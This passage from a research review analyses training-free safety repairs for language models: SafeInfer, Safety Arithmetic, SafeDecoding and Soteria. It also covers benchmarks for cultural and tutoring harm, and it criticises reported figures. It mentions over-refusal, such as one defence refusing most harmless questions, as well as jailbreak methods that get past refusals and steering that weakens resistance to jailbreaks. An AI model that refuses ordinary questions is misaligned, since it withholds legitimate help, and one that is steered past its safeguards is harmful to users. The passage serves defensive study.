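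- where p is at least q, the token keeps the score p
- where q is larger, its score becomes p × (p/q)^(λ/(1−λ))

Dividing each score by the total then gives the new probabilities. For λ = 0.99 the exponent is 99. "Sure" gets a score of 0.50 × (0.50/0.90)⁹⁹, which is practically zero, while "Sorry" keeps 0.45 and the other tokens keep 0.05. After division, the model has a probability of about 0.90 of starting with "Sorry" and 0.10 of starting with one of the other tokens. At λ = 0.5, "Sure" would still have a probability of about 0.36, with 0.58 for "Sorry" and 0.06 for the other tokens.

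A setting of 0.99 thus nearly bans some tokens. If the target gives a token a probability of 0.40 and the harmful model gives it 0.42, the token loses more than 99% of its score. This can also affect harmless text. When Dekoninck and colleagues used the same formula to reduce toxicity, perplexity improved from 13.5 to 12.1 for Llama-2-13b but worsened from 19.8 to 24.2 for MPT-7b. Banerjee and colleagues found little damage in their own tests. Llama 2 scored 46.5% on MMLU and 22.1% on school mathematics problems, compared with 46.9% and 22.3% before.

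### Decoding does most of the work

These are SafeInfer's attack success rates with each stage alone and with both, in percent.

| Model and test | No repair | Vector only | Decoding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, AdvBench | 20.0 | 14.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama 2, HEx-PHI | 49.1 | 23.6 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 2, pseudocode requests | 86.9 | 87.7 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| Mistral, AdvBench | 65.0 | 54.2 | 22.3 | 21.5 |
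| Mistral, HarmEval | 35.1 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 29.1 |

For Llama 2 on HEx-PHI, decoding alone achieved nearly all of the reduction, and on AdvBench it did slightly better than the full method. The safety vector alone made Mistral 11 points worse on HarmEval. The vector helped mainly on pseudocode requests, where adding it to decoding lowered the rate by another 12 points. A user could leave it out and get most of the benefit from a simpler system.

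Banerjee and colleagues also tested SafeInfer against five jailbreak methods, which disguise or rewrite a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. The attacks succeeded on 29% to 52% of AdvBench requests against unprotected Llama 2, and on 0% to 7% with SafeInfer. All five predate SafeInfer, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who knows how the defence works and designs a prompt around it.

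### The comparison with SafeDecoding

Both papers compare their methods with SafeDecoding, which Zhangchen Xu and colleagues published in February 2024. SafeDecoding takes the opposite approach to SafeInfer. It fine-tunes a *safe* expert model and, at the start of an answer, raises the probability of the tokens that the expert favours.

*SafeInfer* reports that Llama 2 with SafeDecoding refused 80.3% of harmless questions that looked dangerous, compared with 20.1% with SafeInfer and 17.8% with neither method. The paper's description of this measure confuses refusal with compliance, but the figures are probably refusal rates, because the one for the unrepaired model matches the refusal rate in *Safety Arithmetic*. If the result is right, much of SafeDecoding's apparent safety came from refusing almost everything sensitive.

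The comparison of attack success rates is less dependable, because the group measured SafeDecoding twice on Llama 2 and got different answers.

| Benchmark | SafeDecoding, measured for Safety Arithmetic | SafeDecoding, measured for SafeInfer | Safety Arithmetic | SafeInfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 8.2 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| DangerousQA | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| NicheHazardQA | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
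| HEx-PHI | 19.8 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 3.6 |

Safety Arithmetic beats SafeDecoding on all four benchmarks by the first measurement but loses on three by the second. A more lenient judge probably doesn't explain the difference on HEx-PHI, since the unrepaired model scored worse there in *SafeInfer* (49.1%) than in *Safety Arithmetic* (42.4%). Neither paper compares the group's two methods directly. The last two columns suggest SafeInfer is stronger on Llama 2, but the samples and the judge's instructions differed.

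In an outside test, *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) applied SafeDecoding to a model trained for helpfulness. The answers stayed helpful, but safety on adult content improved only slightly. The Llama 2 result was nearly the opposite, with the model refusing four in five harmless questions. SafeDecoding's behaviour evidently depends heavily on the expert model and the model it protects, so the one bad result on Llama 2 is weak evidence about the method in general.

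### Built and tested on the same questions

Both methods are training-free only for the target model, since each also needs a second model deliberately trained to be harmful. Safety Arithmetic needs the harmful model only once per model family, to produce a harm vector that can then repair many models fine-tuned from that family. SafeInfer requires more computation because it has to keep its harmful model loaded and run it alongside the target. Dekoninck and colleagues offer a way to reduce the extra computation, in which a part of the formula that takes less compute drafts several tokens and the rest checks them together. Banerjee and colleagues report that this speeds up SafeInfer too, though the harmful model still has to be stored.

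Each paper also tests its method on the dataset used to build it. Safety Arithmetic derives its harm vector from all of NicheHazardQA. SafeInfer takes its safe examples and its harmful training data from HarmEval, a set of roughly 550 questions. They cover eleven categories of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, such as malware, fraud and tailored financial advice. HarmEval includes only questions that GPT-4 classified as harmful and an automatic toxicity scorer rated at least 0.7 out of 1. The toxicity cutoff probably favours blunt questions over politely worded ones.

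The HarmEval test almost certainly included the roughly 100 questions whose harmful answers trained the harmful model. The researchers tested up to 100 questions per category, using every question when a category had fewer, and HarmEval has about 50 in each. SafeInfer's drop from 21.6% to 1.1% on HarmEval is therefore weaker evidence than its results elsewhere.

The overlap doesn't explain the methods' success, however. Llama 2 improved on every benchmark that played no part in building either method. On direct questions, Mistral improved least on the datasets used to build the methods. Its rate fell from 41.1% to 34.3% on NicheHazardQA with Safety Arithmetic, and from 35.1% to 29.1% on HarmEval with SafeInfer. When Hazra and colleagues built the steering vector from a different dataset, Llama 2's AdvBench rate was 7.1% instead of 6.2%. Model size is a more serious limit. All the repaired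 models have about seven billion weights, and Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently.

### Later tests of the same ingredients

Some later papers discuss these methods without testing them. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists SafeInfer as related work but compares its own system with other methods. Banerjee's thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe*, uses Safety Arithmetic as a baseline for Soteria, a multilingual method from the same group, so the comparison is not independent. Outside studies of the methods' individual components are more informative.

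*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a software library that runs many safety methods under one protocol, provides the broadest comparison of weight repairs, but it reports no score for Safety Arithmetic. Its version of task arithmetic *adds* a safety vector, taken from a model with extra safety training, whereas Hazra's group subtracts a harmful one. After fine-tuning on mathematics had mildly damaged Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector raised the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 77.5% to 96.7%. After fine-tuning on code had cut Llama-3.2-3B's rate to 13.6%, the vector raised it only to 68.0%, while a method that trains the model to unlearn harmful answers raised it to 99.1%. Weight arithmetic takes seconds and can work very well, but these results suggest it is a poor choice for a badly damaged model. *SafeTune* also notes that researchers dispute whether safety and ability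 occupy separable parts of the weights, as subtraction assumes.

One of their case studies resembles Safety Arithmetic's two stages. A model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions refused 87.5% of harmful requests. That rose to 93.5% after a weight repair and to 97.5% after steering as well. But the model still cited characteristics such as sex or religion in 83.3% of its answers to a fair-lending test, compared with 66.7% before fine-tuning, a problem that general refusal benchmarks would not have detected.

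Steering has the weakest record of the three ingredients. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that between 29% and 43% of test samples shifted in the direction opposite to the one intended. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traced much of the problem to example pairs whose differences point in inconsistent directions, so that a single vector represents the behaviour badly. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the two sets of examples are clearly separated inside the model. These findings make it less likely that the odd results in Hazra's papers, where steering sometimes raised the rate of harmful answers, were accidents. Measuring how well the safe and unsafe examples separate before relying on the vector would be an easy precaution.

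Steering for other purposes can damage safety too. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors meant to make a model more compliant or better at producing structured data also made it easier to jailbreak, probably because they shift the first few tokens away from a refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) avoided this side effect in three newer models by optimising the vectors so that attacks succeeded no more often than without steering.

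Guided decoding has held up best. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) used a related method on Llama-3.1-8B to counter tokens favoured by the version of the model from before safety training. The success rate of attacks that supply the first words of the model's answer fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most ability scores changed by no more than two points. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports only a minimal rise in false refusals on Llama 2, so defences of this kind need not cause the over-refusal that Banerjee and colleagues measured for SafeDecoding.

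Such defences add less to newer models. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) found that Qwen3 already resisted several kinds of attack so well that extra control over decoding brought little measurable gain. The defences are more promising for models whose refusals were weak from the start or weakened during fine-tuning, and in the 2024 papers those models remained the least safe after repair.

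## Late 2024 to 2026: safety across languages, cultures and school subjects

In the 2024 papers, Hazra's group mostly tested whether a model would answer dangerous requests in English. In later papers, they tested whether edits and repairs still work in other languages, and they counted more things as harm, such as insults to a culture or a tutor that does the student's thinking. Soteria, the group's multilingual repair, works without retraining the target model, but their remedy for cultural offence requires retraining.

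### Edits that don't cross languages

If someone edits a model in English to name Keir Starmer instead of Rishi Sunak as Britain's prime minister, a user who asks in Tamil should get the new name too. In *Breaking Boundaries*, Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024) tested whether edits carry over between languages in this way. They used Google Translate to translate about 550 facts from each of two standard editing datasets, CounterFact and ZsRE, from English into seven languages. In one setting they edited and questioned a model in the same language, and in the other they edited it in English and questioned it in another language.

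Edits lost much of their effect when the edit and the question were in different European languages. The researchers used ROME to edit CounterFact facts into Mistral-7B. For questions in German, French, Italian and Spanish, the model gave the new answer a simple average of 83% of the time when the edit was in the same language as the question, and 51% when it was in English. Even with same-language edits, the model gave the new answer to a reworded question only 28% of the time.

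For the Indian languages, the researchers used a separate specialised model for each. MEMIT edits in Tamil worked 48% of the time in the Tamil model, but edits in English carried over to Tamil only 1% of the time. In the same comparison with ROME, the Kannada model's success rate fell from 21% to 1%. The Hindi results are harder to interpret. With ROME, the Hindi model gave the new answer 2% of the time after an edit in Hindi and 56% after one in English, but the pattern reversed with MEMIT. Banerjee and colleagues don't explain this.

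They also merged the three Indian-language models, hoping to combine their strengths. They computed a task vector for each model and combined the vectors with TIES, the merging method from which Safety Arithmetic took its trimming step. English edits to the merged model succeeded 73% of the time with ROME and 95% with MEMIT, but at most 1% carried over to any of the Indian languages. Merging also reduced the success rate of MEMIT edits made directly in Tamil to 1%, from 48% in the separate Tamil model.

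The researchers suggest that the models' internal representations don't match and that training data for these languages is scarce, but they didn't test either explanation. Vocabulary may also matter, because the Kannada model has its own vocabulary of 49,420 tokens, and the weights for a Kannada word fragment may correspond to something else in the other models.

Translation errors probably account for some of the failures. The researchers found test questions that changed meaning when translated into French and back. The edits were ordinary facts, so the study didn't test refusals. Its relevance to safety is indirect. A company that corrects dangerous medical advice in English can't assume that Hindi or Tamil speakers will get the correction.

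### Soteria and the gap between languages

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, adapted the harm vector to work across languages. They subtracted it only in selected attention heads rather than from the whole model. They found these heads using five harmless tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite, translated into each language.

The search resembles the experiment behind ROME. The researchers show the model worked examples with correct answers and record each head's average output. Then they shuffle the answers in the examples, which makes the model less likely to answer correctly, and put back one head's recorded output at a time. A head's effect is

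P(right answer | shuffled examples, head restored) − P(right answer | shuffled examples)

For example, if restoring a head raises the probability of "Paris" from 10% to 25%, its effect is 15 percentage points. The researchers average each head's effects over all tasks and keep the heads with the highest scores. None of the five tasks involves harm, so the search finds heads that matter for doing tasks in a given language, although the researchers describe them as the ones most responsible for harmful content.

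Next, they compute a harm vector as in Safety Arithmetic, but set it to zero everywhere except in each chosen head's output matrix, which converts the head's result into the form that later layers use. Then they subtract what remains from the model's weights. In a model with eight billion weights, Soteria changes the output matrices of 512 of the roughly 1,024 attention heads, or about half. Each matrix has 128 × 4,096 entries, so Soteria changes about 268 million weights, or 3% of the model.

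The group tested Soteria on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Mistral and Phi 3.5 in twelve languages. They used MultiJail, an existing set of harmful questions, and XThreatBench, a new dataset of 3,000 prompts, with 25 per language in each of ten categories, including fraud, hate speech and political manipulation. Like HarmEval, XThreatBench has a toxicity cutoff, set at 0.75 out of 1.

The main version of Soteria picks different heads for each language, but the paper's most detailed results are for a universal version, which uses heads that rank highly in at least 75% of the languages. The table shows the universal version's attack success rates in percent, as simple averages over the four models.

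| Languages | MultiJail: before → after | XThreatBench: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource: English, Chinese, German, French, Spanish | 28.6 → 12.7 | 15.7 → 9.5 |
| Mid-resource: Arabic, Thai, Bulgarian, Hindi | 29.6 → 19.3 | 19.7 → 16.6 |
| Low-resource: Bengali, Tamil, Telugu | 25.6 → 17.4 | 15.5 → 12.3 |

On these tests, the universal version of Soteria made the models safer in all three language groups, but it helped most in the languages with the most training text. As a result, the models went from giving slightly fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones to giving more.

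Banerjee and colleagues write that unrepaired models' rates of unsafe responses on MultiJail often exceed 60% in low-resource languages, but their table shows rates from 5% to 52%. Mistral's 5% in Telugu may partly reflect poor Telugu rather than good safeguards. On XThreatBench, Phi 3.5 became less safe in five languages after the repair, and its rate in Thai rose from 5% to 16%.

Soteria had almost no effect on general ability. Llama 3.1's MMLU score, for example, went from 73.0% to 72.9%. The researchers also report that the language-specific version beat Safety Arithmetic. On MultiJail in high-resource languages, Llama 3.1 gave harmful responses about 15–20% of the time with Soteria and 25–30% with Safety Arithmetic.

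The language-specific version works only if the operator knows which language a request is in, but many people mix languages within a sentence. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) found that words signalling danger influence a model less in mixed-language text, so the model may miss the harmful intent.

Explanations in English can also mislead people who check a model's decisions. In a 2026 paper at the EMNLP conference, Banerjee, Pranav Jha, Hazra and Mukherjee asked models to explain in English how they had classified text in other languages. The words the models cited as evidence sometimes matched human choices better than those cited in native-language explanations, but they had less influence on the models' decisions. The researchers recommend checking explanations in the language of the input.

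In *Turning Logic Against Itself*, Rachneet Sachdeva, Hazra and Iryna Gurevych (2025) showed that models' reasoning could be used to bypass their safeguards, and proposed two reasoning-based defences.

### Measuring cultural harm

A model that writes fluent Bengali can still produce text that insults Bengalis. *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) defines cultural harm as damage to a culture caused by misrepresenting, marginalising or erasing its beliefs, practices, language or identity. The paper distinguishes cultural harm from general harm by its target. It classes a question that assumes gay couples exploit the adoption system as general harm, because that prejudice exists in many cultures, and a question that assumes Bengalis exploit the poor as cultural harm, because it attacks one community's identity.

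The test covers eleven cultures, each represented by a language, such as Arabic, Japanese or US English. An unaligned model wrote hostile questions on topics from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. GPT-4 and a toxicity scorer filtered them, and seven students per culture removed irrelevant or meaningless ones. The "global" questions are the same for every culture apart from an opening such as "Specifically in Bengali culture". The "local" questions are about subjects that are sensitive in one culture, such as dowry.

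Most of the nine models did much worse on local questions. Mistral-7B's rate of harmful answers rose from 17.7% on global questions to 72.0% on local ones, and Qwen 2's rose from 15.1% to 79.3%. The researchers attribute this to safety training that ignores most cultural nuances. But when they led up to the same local questions over several turns, Qwen 2's rate fell to 8.6%. They suggest this is because the questions seem more normal in context. The judge may also have lowered the rate, since it rated each conversation as a whole and was told to choose "Not-Harmful" when unsure.

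The paper describes slightly more than 30 local questions per culture, but its published percentages fit 70 questions for Arabic, 11 for Russian and apparently only two for US English. The counts implied for all the cultures add up to exactly 348, the total the paper gives. With so few questions for some cultures, comparisons between individual cultures are weak. The researchers also say they chose global questions that most models had answered harmfully, so the average rate of harmful answers across models should be above 50%, but the published scores average 27%. The models may have answered differently the second time, but the paper doesn't discuss the difference.

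### A remedy that does train the model

Banerjee and colleagues then trained three of the models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They credit feedback from diverse annotators in their abstract, but other models wrote and ranked the answers to the harmful questions. In some pairs, a safe answer from a Llama model was preferred to a harmful one from Mistral. In others, GPT-4 chose between two safe Llama answers. The trained models therefore learned standards of respect from Llama and GPT-4 that people from the eleven cultures might not share.

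The group compared two training methods. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) does something similar and also trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to single questions.

| Model and test | Before | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
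| Phi, global | 9.3 | 32.6 | 3.1 |
| Mistral, global | 17.7 | 14.7 | 3.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, global | 36.1 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| Phi, local | 35.6 | 56.4 | 2.4 |
| Mistral, local | 72.0 | 38.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, local | 35.0 | 14.1 | 2.2 |

ORPO reduced harmful answers to about 3% or less in every case. The paper's headline result, a drop in Mistral's rate from 71.96% to 3.07%, mistakenly compares the local score before training with the global score after it. The local score after training was 2.35%.

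DPO more than tripled Phi's rate on global questions. The researchers say DPO lacks ORPO's penalty for unsafe answers, but this doesn't explain why DPO helped Llama 2. They used default settings for both methods, so poor tuning for Phi is another possible cause.

Over-refusal on XSTest barely changed after training. But XSTest isn't designed to test whether a model now avoids harmless questions about dowry or immigration, which is the most likely side effect of training on hostile questions about those subjects.

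### When a correct answer counts as harm

*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest definition of harm, and applies it to AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A tutor that replies "No, x = 5" and shows every step is correct and polite, but Hazra and colleagues count the reply as unsafe. A safe tutor would ask the student to put 2 into the equation, see that the left side equals 11, and try again.

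They base this on research that found students learned less when they exploited hints in older tutoring software to get answers. In their view, learning requires "productive struggle", which a fluent chatbot makes easier than ever to avoid. They divide the risks into 11 dimensions and 48 narrower ones. These include risks to thinking, such as relying on the tutor for every step, as well as problems with motivation, academic honesty, factual errors and emotional attachment to the tutor.

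The benchmark has 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations in which a student becomes more insistent over five to eight turns. In one conversation, the student first asks the tutor to explain a word problem about socks and ends by begging the tutor to solve it. The group tested ten open models and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using votes from three other models to classify each response as harmful or not.

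According to the abstract, "pedagogical failures" rose from 17.7% for single questions to 77.8% in conversations. These figures cover only one of the 11 dimensions, the student's relationship with the tutor, which includes over-trust and dependence. (The averages for the ten open models in the published tables are 19.0% and 78.1%.) Across all dimensions, average harm rose by 6 to 11 points, depending on the subject, but factual and conceptual errors fell from 60.5% to 11.9%.

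Hazra and colleagues also write that every model's harm rate exceeded 60% on at least five dimensions for single questions, but GPT-5-mini's did so on three at most. GPT-5-mini was by far the safest model on single questions, with an average harm rate of 34% across all dimensions and subjects, but its average rose to 76% in conversations. The open models' rates rose less because most were already high. GPT-5-mini's result is stronger evidence than the headline figure that testing a tutor on single questions can make it look much safer than it is. However, the two formats use different questions, so the increase doesn't show how the same exchange would have developed over time.

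### Objections to the tutoring standard

Giving a student the answer is sometimes good teaching. A beginner may learn more from studying one complete solution than from failing repeatedly, and an adult who wants to check a result doesn't need a lesson. *SafeTutors* includes the risk of explanations that are too hard for the student, but it doesn't separately measure withholding help, the tutoring equivalent of over-refusal, so a tutor that answered every question with another question might score well on many of its dimensions.

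The definitions are also very strict. One counts a response as harmful if it offers information or hints without first making the student recall something, which would cover many ordinary explanations. In chemistry, Qwen2.5-72B gave away the answer in 37.9% of its responses to single questions. On the dimension covering harm to the student's thinking, the judges found harm in 66.0% of its responses. Many of the "unsafe" responses were probably explanations that demanded too little of the student.

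No real students took part. A model wrote the student's messages in advance, so the student says "I'm stuck" on the fourth turn even if the tutor gave an excellent hint on the third. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable test of whether a tutor gives in to pressure but a poor test of learning, even though the group also asked a model to judge whether the student had learned anything. Hazra and colleagues cite randomised trials in which AI tutoring matched or beat active classroom teaching in the short term, especially when the system guided students through the work. Those trials support the paper's advice on tutor design, but they also suggest that high harm rates on a benchmark needn't mean that students learn less.

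### Steering away from toxic word problems

*SafeTutors* measures poor teaching but doesn't test a remedy. In *SafeMath*, Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested a training-free remedy for a more familiar problem, harmful content in school arithmetic. They created ToxicGSM, a dataset of about 1,920 problems, by rewriting arithmetic problems as violent, hateful or otherwise harmful stories while keeping the calculations the same. Their method adds two steering vectors while the model runs, one towards safe answers and one towards correct mathematics. In a model called LlamaMath, it raised accuracy from 84.9% to 89.8%, and the share of answers that human raters considered safe from 40.5% to 50%.

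Half of the rated answers were therefore still unsafe. Basu and colleagues also tried the steering vector from Safety Arithmetic, but it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 64.1% in LlamaMath and from 77.7% to 32.4% in the newer Qwen3. The 2024 paper had reported only small losses of ability, so a steering method that barely reduces one model's abilities may need to be tested again on another model.
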